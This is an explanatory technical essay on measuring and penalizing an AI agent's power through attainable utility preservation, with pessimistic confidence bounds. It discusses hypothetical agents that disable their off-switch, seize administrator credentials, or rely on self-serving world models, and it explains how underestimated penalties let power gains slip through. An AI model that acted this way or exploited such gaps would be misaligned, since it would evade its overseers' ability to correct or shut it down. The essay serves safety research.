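# Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware estimation of an AI agent's power

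## Penalties on an agent's power and the estimates behind them

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a company's computer network. Its designers usually train it with rewards, which are numbers that score how well it is doing at a task. AI safety researchers use "power" to mean the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its current situation. Power helps with almost any task, so an agent that learns its task well may also learn to collect money, access rights or protection from being switched off, whether or not anyone wanted that. One proposed remedy is a power penalty, which reduces the agent's reward when it has or gains power.

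A penalty on an agent's power depends on an estimate of how much power each action brings. If the estimate is too low, the agent can gain some power without being penalized for it. A pessimistic estimate is set deliberately high, so that unknown power counts as large. No published experiment appears to have penalized an agent using a pessimistic estimate of its own power. The evidence comes from related work on harm bounds, side-effect penalties, and offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot check what the record leaves out.

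### Value, power and empowerment

Most of the theory uses a simplified world called a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. In state s the agent picks an action a, and a transition function T(s, a) gives the probability of each state that may come next. A goal is a reward function R, which attaches a number to every state. The discounted return of a run adds up its rewards and counts later ones for less:

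R(s₀) + γ·R(s₁) + γ²·R(s₂) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ near 1 gives rewards in the distant future almost as much weight as the next one. The optimal value V(s, R), also called attainable utility, is the best expected return the agent could get for goal R from state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the best expected return for the same goal if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

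Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power by averaging attainable utility over many goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over goals R drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front converts the result to an average reward per future step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can either stay or move to a second state and remain there, it has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

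A state's power depends heavily on the distribution of goals. If the only goal considered is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues address this by shuffling which states get which rewards, and prove that under most shuffles, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer.

Thorstad (2026) criticizes that line of work in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pointing out that power in this sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and need not come at anyone's expense. His example is "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. Dreamland scores as high power because it offers so many states to choose among. Thorstad's target is the argument that AI will disempower humanity, but his example also applies to penalties. A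 penalty on this quantity would penalize an agent for going off to count sheep, even though this is harmless. Better estimation would not help, because the agent really would have high power in this sense.

Empowerment, the other common measure, does without goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions to what its sensors later register. For a single step, with S′ the next state:

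Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the action carries about the next state, and the maximum runs over all the ways the agent could randomize its actions. If every action leads to the same state, empowerment is zero. In a deterministic environment, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so eight reachable states give three bits.

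The two measures can give conflicting results. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which a state's empowerment keeps changing depending on whether one looks an even or an odd number of steps ahead, while its power settles to a fixed value. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a relative of Turner's measure, built from the probability of attaining each goal in a family. It proves that an agent able to attain many goals must have a certain minimum of empowerment. The converse is false, because an agent can have enormous influence over things that no goal in the family depends on. In randomly generated one-step worlds, the two scores were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time. Capping empowerment therefore puts some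 limit on the ability to attain goals, but empowerment is a poor substitute for power when deciding which of two actions to penalize more.

### From penalizing empowerment to attainable utility preservation

Researchers mostly used empowerment as something for an agent to maximize, a built-in drive to pick up keys and stay away from walls. The proposal to penalize it instead goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Such a penalty would discourage agents from entering positions where they could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there.

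They also explained why the idea "as written would not quite work". Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how large the effects of that control are. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. If someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even though nothing important has changed. And a robot penalized for having options might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

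Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, goes back to goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue and which serve only to measure what it could achieve. Each has its own Q-value, Qᵢ. The method compares every action with a baseline action, doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

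Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of penalty cancels. It multiplies the charge, which is the power attributed to the action when the agent computes the penalty. Scale(s) adjusts for the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. By default it is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so an action that leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal has a charge of 1.

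AUP is relevant to power because the absolute value bars in its formula make it penalize gains in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals as well as losses. The method grew out of work on side effects, where the worry is that the agent will ruin something, and a penalty on losses alone would cover that. But a penalty on losses would not deter an agent from disabling its off-switch to avoid being shut down, because an agent that stays on can pursue every auxiliary goal better than one that is off. AUP penalizes that gain, and it also penalizes smashing a vase if some auxiliary goal involves vases. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

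AUP can penalize an action too little even when the agent knows exactly how its world works. This happens in the off-switch example if the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. The Q-value for doing nothing now assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on, which means disabling the switch then. The Q-values for disabling the switch now and doing nothing now therefore differ by only 1. Compared with an actual shutdown, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's default γ of 0.996. Turner and colleagues fix this by having the agent simulate several steps of inaction and compare the results. The simulation needs a world model, a hypothesis that predicts what follows from each action, and the simulating agents in their experiments had perfect ones.

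In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the thesis that brings together AUP and the theory of power, Turner (2022) states that the work offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

### Chance and ignorance

Every formula above takes the transition function T as given, and T already includes chance. If a door opens on half of all attempts, T gives that probability as one-half, attainable utility averages over the two outcomes, and more experience will not make the next attempt more predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The agent has this kind of uncertainty when it does not know whether the door opens half the time, always or never. A power formula computed with one transition function does not account for epistemic uncertainty. It returns a single figure that does not show how many observations support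 it.

Amodei and colleagues describe a separate kind of failure, in which a designer specifies the right objective but the system can still do harm because it decides from poor data or with too crude a model. A correctly specified penalty can fail in the same way. Salge and colleagues similarly note that an agent calculates only an approximation of its empowerment, skewed by the quality of its world model, while its actual empowerment depends on its body and the world.

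Most obviously, an agent may not know the transitions, meaning where an action leads or how often. Empowerment depends on them, since every term of the full formula, as written out in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), contains the probability of the next state given the action. Errors in the transitions can also be self-serving. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) warns that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, and with them wishful thinking. That paper is about an AI that looks after human power, but an agent penalized for its own power would also benefit from a model in which its actions bring it none.

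A penalty based on what the agent currently knows how to do can also miss power that depends on actions it has never tried. An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper on power describes an agent with an astronomically large number of actions. From the start it can go left, to a place with two possible final states, or right, to a place with three. Two of the three on the right are each reached by just one action, and the agent won't find either action by chance in any reasonable time. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected best reward among n final states is n/(n + 1). The left side is therefore worth 2/3. The right side is worth 3/4 to an agent that knows every action, but only 1/2 to this one, which knows how to reach only one final state there. The penalty would therefore steer the agent to the right, where it could gain more power by finding the missing actions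 later.

(There is something to be said for the lower figure. As the appendix also notes, there exists a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, and it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. Power that an agent could never learn to use may not deserve a charge. The difficulty is to tell in advance which power that is.)

Finally, the values themselves may be wrong even where data are plentiful. AUP agents learn their auxiliary Q-values by trial and error while they learn the task. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges to its correct value, but only in the limit of infinite exploration, and their agents trained for 6,000 episodes. After finite training, the penalty is based on the difference between two imperfect estimates, and the formula does not correct for their error.

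### The unlabelled credential

For example, an agent working on a computer network might find an unlabeled access credential. Taking it would add 0.3 to the agent's task reward, perhaps by saving a slow detour. The agent has two world models. Under world model 1, to which it gives probability 0.9, the credential opens nothing else of interest, and attainable utility, averaged over the auxiliary goals, stays at 0.2. Under world model 2, which has probability 0.1, the credential belongs to an administrator, and taking it raises attainable utility to 0.9. Doing nothing leaves attainable utility at 0.2 under both models. The penalty weight λ and the scale are both 1.

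Login details are a realistic example. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated a language-model agent's empowerment at 0.268 bits for typing valid login details on a shop's administration site and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The negative figure can only be estimation error, since true empowerment is never below zero.

The charge for taking the credential depends on what the agent does with its doubt:

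| Estimate used | Attainable utility if taken | Charge | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable world model | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average over both models | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Upper bound (the worse model) | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent takes the credential in the first two cases and leaves it alone only in the last. The estimate from the most probable model leaves out the danger entirely. The average includes it, but weights the large gain in power by its one-in-ten probability, so a modest reward easily outweighs the resulting penalty. With these numbers, the average would stop the agent only if world model 2 had a probability above 3/7, or about 43%. The upper bound stops the agent however improbable world model 2 is, as long as that model stays on the list, but nine times out of ten the agent gives up 0.3 of reward for no benefit.

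The result also depends on the scale. AUP's default scale is the value of doing nothing, which is 0.2 here. With that scale, the average penalty would be 0.07/0.2 = 0.35, just enough to outweigh the reward, so the agent would leave the credential alone even without pessimism.

Suppose instead that the agent knows the credential comes from a batch in which the network gave administrator rights to a randomly chosen tenth of the credentials. The 0.1 is now the probability of a random event within a single world model. Attainable utility after taking the credential is 0.27, and the penalty is 0.07. An upper bound over world models also gives 0.07, because there is only one model.

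## What an upper bound on power has to cover

The credential example has only two world models, with exact values, so anyone can read off the upper bound. An agent that learns from data has estimates that contain errors, and it compares many actions before picking one. AUP's penalty is also a difference divided by a scale, so raising every estimate doesn't always raise the penalty.

### Which direction is cautious

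Most pessimistic methods in reinforcement learning lower value estimates, usually to keep an agent from choosing an action because its value was overestimated. TD3, a widely used algorithm, therefore trains two estimates of each value and uses the smaller one.

For power, the cautious direction is up. If an auxiliary Q-value is too low, the penalty misses power that the agent really has. A designer who copied TD3 and took the smaller of two auxiliary values would make this worse. The methods to borrow are the ones that overestimate value on purpose. Researchers developed many of them to encourage exploration, since an agent that assumes the best about an untried action will go and try it. In a power penalty the same high value carries a minus sign, so it keeps the agent away. (An agent that is also cautious about its task needs a low estimate of task reward and a high estimate of auxiliary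 value in the same calculation.)

The closest work to this problem is in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward while keeping a running total of some cost, such as collisions, under a limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that learning tends to push reward estimates too high and cost estimates too low, because the agent seeks out high rewards and low costs. They compared the cost estimates learned by two standard algorithms with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were consistently too low.

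Both errors can affect a power penalty. The update for an auxiliary Q-value uses the estimated value of the best next action, so noise biases the estimate of attainable utility upward, as it does with reward. But the agent then favours actions with a low estimated penalty, so noise biases the chosen action's estimated penalty downward, as it does with a cost. The first error doesn't reliably offset the second, because it can raise the estimated values of both acting and doing nothing, and much of it then cancels in the difference.

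### Choosing among noisy charges

Suppose 20 actions would give an agent exactly the same power, and its estimate for each is right on average, with an independent, normally distributed error. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, it will underestimate that action's power by about 1.87 standard deviations on average, because the lowest estimate is the one with the largest downward error.

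Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it applies to any decision based on noisy estimates. A version of it occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the mean winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

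The effect grows with the number of actions, though slowly:

| Actions compared | Average underestimate of the lowest charge, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 |

The agent must add a margin at least as large as the figure in the right-hand column to avoid underestimating the chosen action's power on average. For n actions, a margin of √(2 ln n) standard deviations is always large enough. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this simple formula along with more exact ones. The simple formula is rather larger than necessary when n is small, giving 2.45 for 20 actions.

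An upper bound on power can be reliable for any single action and still often fail for the one the agent picks. A margin of 1.645 standard deviations covers the true power of any one action 95% of the time. With 20 equally powerful actions, it covers the one the agent picks only if it covers all of them, which happens 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes a margin of 2.8 standard deviations.

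These figures assume that all the actions are equally powerful, and the effect shrinks when they are not. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, put the average error for three options at 0.85 standard deviations if the true values are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two, so the effect shrinks much more slowly than it reported. Errors that all the estimates share don't affect which action has the lowest estimate, but they can still change the choice between acting and doing nothing, because doing nothing has a charge of zero by definition.

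The problem is worse when some estimates are less accurate than others. Suppose an agent knows the power penalties for ten familiar actions exactly, while its estimates for ten unfamiliar actions have a standard deviation of 1. All 20 actions are in fact equally powerful. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, it will pick an unfamiliar one 1,023 times out of 1,024. Adding the same margin to every estimate would not change this, because their order would stay the same. Adding twice each estimate's standard deviation raises the unfamiliar estimates by 2 and leaves the familiar ones unchanged, so the agent picks an unfamiliar action only about one time in five.

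Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard algorithm that reuses old data severely underestimated its costs and exceeded its cost limit. The errors also spread, because each underestimate became a training target for other values. When the researchers trained several cost estimators and used their mean plus a margin of two standard deviations, this gave an approximate upper bound on the true cost, and the agent kept to the limit better. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased cost estimates among the reasons why such agents violate their constraints.

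Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that adjusts each estimate using prior beliefs. If the prior is right, this removes the disappointment on average, but it doesn't make the estimate pessimistic. In the credential example, the average charge was already a correct Bayesian average, and the agent still took the credential.

A margin for noise also does not protect against a model of the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a noiseless example in which the decision-maker fits a model that cannot match the true curve, then picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The predicted outcome is comparable to the best achievable one, but the actual outcome is zero. The model can be accurate on the data and still fail, because optimizing leads to choices where its predictions are wrong. Similarly, if a model cannot represent an action's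 power, the estimated power penalty for that action could be low, with a tiny standard deviation.

### Bounding a difference

Subtracting the upper bounds of the two Q-values in AUP's penalty does not always give an upper bound on the penalty. Suppose that under one world model the action has a Q-value of 0.9 and doing nothing has a Q-value of 0.2, and that under another model the values are swapped. Both upper bounds are 0.9, so the calculated penalty is 0, even though the true change is 0.7 under either model.

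A valid bound has to pair the top of one range with the bottom of the other. Let attainable utility for some auxiliary goal lie between L(a) and U(a) after the action, and between L(∅) and U(∅) after doing nothing. If the action raises attainable utility, it raises it by at most U(a) − L(∅). If the action lowers it, the loss is at most U(∅) − L(a). So

|Q(a) − Q(∅)| ≤ max{ U(a) − L(∅), U(∅) − L(a) }

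The designer therefore needs lower bounds as well as upper ones. A penalty on gains alone would use only the first term, but that term still includes a lower bound on the baseline.

The trouble with separate intervals is that they can charge for uncertainty that has nothing to do with the action. Imagine an agent that doesn't know whether its account already has administrator rights. Under one model its attainable utility is 0.2 whether or not it opens a certain text file, and under the other it is 0.9 either way. Both intervals run from 0.2 to 0.9, so the formula charges 0.7 for opening the file. The alternative is to compute the difference within each world model m and take the largest:

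Joint bound = max over m of |Qₘ(a) − Qₘ(∅)|

Here the joint bound is correctly 0, because opening the file makes no difference under either model. The joint bound can never exceed the separate one, because each model's two values lie within their respective intervals.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied the same problem for ordinary returns. A company wants to replace its current policy only if the new one is certain to do at least as well. In their example, there are two possible cases, and the company doesn't know which one holds. The new policy's return is 11 in the first and −9 in the second, while the old policy's is 10 and −10, so the new policy is better by 1 either way. The standard test rejects it because its worst case, −9, is below the old policy's best case, 10. If the uncertainty is large, even the old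 policy can fail this test against itself. Using separate intervals for power would likewise penalize the agent by U(∅) − L(∅) for doing nothing. A designer can set that one penalty to zero by hand, but not the penalty for every harmless action that has nearly the same effect as doing nothing.

A decision rule that compares within one model can still be cautious. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses this kind of comparison for treatment decisions based on data that hidden factors may have skewed. Its best rule keeps the baseline decision whenever the range of possible effects includes zero.

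The joint bound can be hard to compute. With a short list of world models, the agent can work out the difference under each. When the models form a continuous range around an estimate, Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm handles every large case efficiently. The problem becomes tractable if the consequences of the baseline policy are certain, and their practical method assumes this. The assumption is reasonable for a company that has run the old policy for years. It is much less reasonable for power, because attainable utility after one idle step depends on everything the agent could do afterwards, and a long record of idleness contains no information about those actions.

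### The scale is a denominator

AUP divides its penalty by a scale, which by default is the value of doing nothing, so overestimating the scale makes the scaled penalty too low. If the penalty is at most 0.7 and the scale is between 0.2 and 0.9, the scaled penalty could be as high as 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A programmer who replaced every Q-value in the formula with its upper bound would divide by 0.9 instead and get only 0.78.

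The cautious choice is a lower bound on the scale, but if that bound is 0.01, the charge becomes 70 and the agent will refuse almost everything. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to use the penalty of some mild action as the scale. This has the same problem and may be worse, because with separate intervals the lower bound on a mild action's penalty is zero whenever the action's interval overlaps the interval for doing nothing.

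Computing the whole ratio within each world model can give a tighter bound than bounding its terms separately. Suppose the action raises attainable utility from 0.2 to 0.3 under one model and from 0.6 to 0.9 under another. The increase is half of the baseline value in both, so the joint penalty is 0.5. Separate bounds combine the 0.9 from the second model with the 0.2 from the first, which gives (0.9 − 0.2)/0.2 = 3.5.

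Another option is to drop the scale, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, where the penalty is an average over the auxiliary goals. This makes the penalty weight λ harder to interpret. In the original grid worlds, finishing the task ended all auxiliary value and so had a penalty of exactly 1 before weighting, which is why the agent never finished if λ was above 1. Without the scale, λ has no such clear threshold. In the later experiments, which used a game with billions of states, a larger λ made the agent more conservative until it stopped moving.

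### Several auxiliary goals

With more than one auxiliary goal, the designer has to decide whether to look for the worst model before or after averaging. Write dᵢ(m) for the change in attainable utility for goal i under model m. For N goals,

max over m of (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ(m) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ max over m of dᵢ(m)

The left side uses a single worst model for the average, while the right side uses a separate worst model for each goal. The inequality holds because no single model can give a goal a larger change than that goal's worst model does.

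Suppose the credential opens either the payroll system or the mail server, but not both. One auxiliary goal gains 0.7 only from payroll access, and the other gains 0.7 only from mail access. Choosing the worst model separately for each goal gives an average of 0.7, which is the value for a credential that opens both. Choosing a single worst model for both goals gives 0.35. With N goals, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of N, and Turner and colleagues used 30 goals by default in the grid worlds.

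The larger figure is still a valid upper bound, and it is often easier to get because the agent can handle each goal separately. But the agent then needs many more bounds to hold at once. With 20 actions and 30 goals, it has to cover 600 differences. If their errors are independent, covering all of them 95% of the time requires a margin of about 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 for 20 differences.

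### A price or a limit

Once the agent has an upper bound on its power, it can either subtract λ times the bound from the reward or refuse any action for which the bound exceeds a fixed limit.

With a weighted penalty, an agent making a single choice prefers an action to doing nothing only if the extra reward is at least λ times the upper bound on power. If the bound is valid, the true value is then at most the extra reward divided by λ. This guarantee weakens as the reward grows. With λ = 1, the agent left the credential alone when it was worth 0.3. If the credential were worth 0.8, the agent would take it, along with any administrator rights it carries, because the reward would exceed the penalty of 0.7 by 0.1. A limit of 0.5 on the upper bound would rule out taking the credential at any reward.

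Limits are more sensitive than weighted penalties to errors in the estimate. As Wu and colleagues point out, reward estimates can be far off and still be useful as long as they rank the actions correctly, whereas the agent has to compare a cost estimate with an absolute threshold. An error of 0.02 may hardly change a weighted penalty, but under a limit it can turn a forbidden action into a permitted one. An upper bound makes such mistakes rarer, but it also rules out some policies that respect the limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses an upper bound to assess safety in offline reinforcement learning, with the same drawback. Combining a limit with separate intervals is especially awkward, because even doing nothing may exceed the limit, which leaves the agent with no permitted action.

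A limit on power also has to cover gains that add up over many steps. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that same step, so an agent limited to 0.05 per step could gain 0.05 twenty times in a row without breaking the limit. A weighted penalty would penalize all twenty gains. Safe reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by applying its limits to totals over a whole run.

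## Confidence bounds on how well the agent could pursue other goals

The simplest way to bound attainable utility is to record how often each action leads to each outcome. Suppose an agent on a network can run a maintenance command once per job, and the command gives it administrator rights with unknown probability p. As with the credential, attainable utility is 0.9 with those rights and 0.2 without them, so the penalty for running the command is 0.7p.

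If n earlier runs all failed to give the rights, the probability of such a record was (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded ln 20, and the approximation is good once n reaches about 30.

| Earlier runs, all without success | Upper bound on p | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
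| 300 | 0.0099 | 0.007 |

If the command adds 0.3 to the task reward and λ is 1, the penalty falls below the reward after six failures. If the command adds 0.01, this takes 209 failures. Someone has to supply those runs safely, because the agent would not make the first ones on its own.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overestimate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. A power penalty built this way intentionally has the same bias.

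Changing the confidence level changes only the constant in the bound, which is ln(1/δ) for a failure probability of δ. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If an agent has 1,000 such commands, the constant must be about 9.9 for all 1,000 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. Matching the bound for a single command at 95% confidence then takes only about three times as much data per command.

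### Extended value iteration

An agent often needs several steps to gain power, and it may be unsure about each one. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCRL2, an algorithm that accounts for all these uncertainties at once by planning as if the most favourable world model consistent with its data were true. They designed it for exploration, but a power penalty needs only the high value its planner computes.

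The agent starts by counting. N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and the estimated distribution p̂ records how often each next state followed. Around each estimate the agent draws a confidence region, which contains every distribution p that satisfies

Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ d(s, a), where d(s, a) = √( 14·S·ln(2·A·t/δ) / max{1, N(s, a)} )

The sum runs over all next states s′. The world has S states, the agent can choose among A actions, and it has reached time step t. The radius d halves when the count quadruples.

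The planner then picks the most favourable distribution in the region. To do this, it adds d/2 to the probability of the most valuable next state (stopping at 1) and takes the same amount away from the least valuable ones, beginning with the worst. It uses the result to update its values and repeats the whole procedure until they settle. For an auxiliary goal with reward function R, the update is

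U(s, a) ← (1 − γ)·R(s) + γ · max over p in the region of Σ p(s′)·max over b of U(s′, b)

Here b is the agent's next action. The factor 1 − γ keeps U between 0 and 1 if the rewards are.

UCRL2 maximizes average reward without a discount. The discounted form comes from Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). They prove that each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge to the same answer from any starting point. They also give every untried action the highest possible value. Their method allows for uncertain rewards, but here the designer wrote the auxiliary rewards and knows them.

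The result is an upper bound if the true distribution lies inside the region, because the planner could have chosen it. The regions depend only on the transitions, so one 95% guarantee covers every auxiliary goal. The agent no longer needs a wider margin for each extra goal, but it must run the planner once per goal. The planner can still choose a different world model for each goal, as with the credential that opens either payroll or mail but not both. If the planner picks the least favourable distribution instead, the same procedure gives the lower bound that the baseline needs.

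### Three states and 240 tries

A simple example has three states: ordinary, control and lockout. The reward for the auxiliary goal is 0.2 per step in the ordinary state, 0.9 in control and 0 in lockout, and the discount rate is 0.9. Control and lockout are permanent. In the ordinary state, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try to gain control. In 240 tries across many separate runs, it has stayed in the ordinary state 216 times, been locked out 24 times and never gained control.

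Taken at face value, the counts say that trying is pointless, and attainable utility in the ordinary state is 0.2. For a single uncertain distribution, Strehl and Littman's radius is

d = √( 2·[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

With S = 3, δ = 0.05 and n = 240, this comes to 0.20. The planner therefore raises the probability of control from 0 to 0.1 and lowers that of lockout from 0.1 to 0. The value of the ordinary state starts at 0.2, rises to 0.26, 0.31 and 0.36 in the first three rounds, and settles at 0.53. It ends up so high because the agent can keep trying, and a one-in-ten chance of control per try, with no risk of lockout, almost guarantees control in the end.

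UCRL2's own radius for the same data is 1.31 at t = 241. It is wider because it is used in a proof that must cover all states, actions and time steps. With this radius, the probability of control can be as high as 0.66, and the upper bound becomes 0.80.

Both regions are wider than necessary for an outcome that has never occurred. By the 3/n rule, control should have a probability of at most 0.0125, an eighth of what the narrower region allows. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) start from a better-shaped region. It contains every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimate (a measure of how badly the distribution fits the data) is at most β/n. An outcome never seen can then have a probability of at most 1 − e^(−β/n), which is approximately the 3/n rule when β = 3.

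| Confidence region | Highest probability of control | Upper bound on attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Strehl and Littman | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Kullback-Leibler, β = 3 | 0.012 | 0.20 |

In the last row, trying is no longer worth the risk of lockout even under the most favourable distribution. A proof that covers every state and time step needs a larger β, so the real advantage is smaller than the table shows. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) tightens UCRL2's confidence bounds by using the observed variance of each outcome. An outcome that never happened has zero observed variance, so the width of its bound shrinks like 1/n.

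A high upper bound on attainable utility doesn't guarantee a high penalty. Using Strehl and Littman's region, the penalty for one try is about 0.33 if the agent bounds the values of acting and waiting separately. But if it compares the two within each world model, the difference is never more than 0.04, because an agent that waits now can still try on the next step. AUP's one-step baseline has the same weakness in the off-switch example, and better bounds don't remove it.

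### A bonus instead of a region

The search for the best distribution takes time, and Strehl and Littman also give a cheaper version. It plans with the estimated distribution and adds a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the count:

U(s, a) = (1 − γ)·R(s) + γ · Σ p̂(s′)·max over b of U(s′, b) + β/√N(s, a)

The β here is a new constant. The planner can move at most d/2 of probability from the worst next state to the best, which raises the expected next value by at most d/2 if values lie between 0 and 1. A bonus of γ·d/2 is therefore always enough. In the three-state world this bonus is 0.09, so β is about 1.4 and the upper bound is 0.58 instead of 0.53.

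The bonus is looser because it assumes that every action could lead to the best and worst values anywhere. In return, the agent can use ordinary planning software and doesn't have to sort the next states by value in every update. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) develops the idea further, with bonuses designed to make the computed values upper bounds on the optimal ones with high probability. A designer who borrows exploration code for a power penalty should check the size of the bonus, because a bonus too small to give a valid bound can still make an agent explore.

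### How much data makes every bound tight

A small set of auxiliary goals may miss some kinds of power, so a designer might want accurate bounds for every possible goal. Research on reward-free exploration shows how much exploration this requires. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that first explores without any reward for a number of episodes of H steps each. The agent then receives a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must use only the data it has already collected to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

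Their algorithm learns policies for reaching each state at each time step. It then collects data by running a random mixture of these policies. The table leaves out constants, logarithms of everything except the number of goals M, and terms that matter only when ε is large.

| Goals to cover | Episodes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal, first algorithm | S²AH⁵/ε² | Jin and colleagues |
| Every goal, best possible | S²AH³/ε² | Ridel and Cohen |
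| M goals known in advance | SAH³·log M/ε² | Chen and Zhang |

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that no algorithm can beat the rate in the second row when transition probabilities can change between steps of an episode. An earlier algorithm by Ménard and colleagues achieved that rate. The third row comes from *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), whose algorithm keeps an optimistic and a conservative estimate for each goal and explores more for goals where the two are far apart.

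The factor S·A appears because every action in every state needs its own samples. The second factor of S comes from covering every goal, since an arbitrary goal could depend on any part of an action's distribution over the S next states. With M known goals, the agent only has to estimate M averages accurately for each action, and the number of samples this takes grows with log M. Halving ε takes four times as many episodes. Because the return can be as large as H, ε can be set as a fixed fraction of H, and the number of episodes then grows in proportion to H rather than H³.

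For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and an error of 1% of the maximum return, the formula for every goal gives 10¹³ episodes. The estimate for AUP's 30 auxiliary goals is about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ episodes. Both figures are rough because they omit constants, but they are very large for a world with only 1,000 states.

Kaufmann and colleagues need somewhat more data than the best rate, but their method is especially convenient for a power penalty. They compute one error bound that holds for every policy and every reward function. Without discounting, for step h of an episode, it is

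E_h(s, a) = min{ H − h, (H − h)·√(2β/n) + Σ p̂(s′)·max over b of E_{h+1}(s′, b) }

The square root covers the error in the current transition, and the sum carries back errors from later steps. Adding E to the estimated attainable utility for any goal gives an upper bound, and subtracting it gives a lower one. The agent can therefore compute E once and use it for any number of goals. The drawback is that E is always computed along the most uncertain actions, even if they would be useless for the goal.

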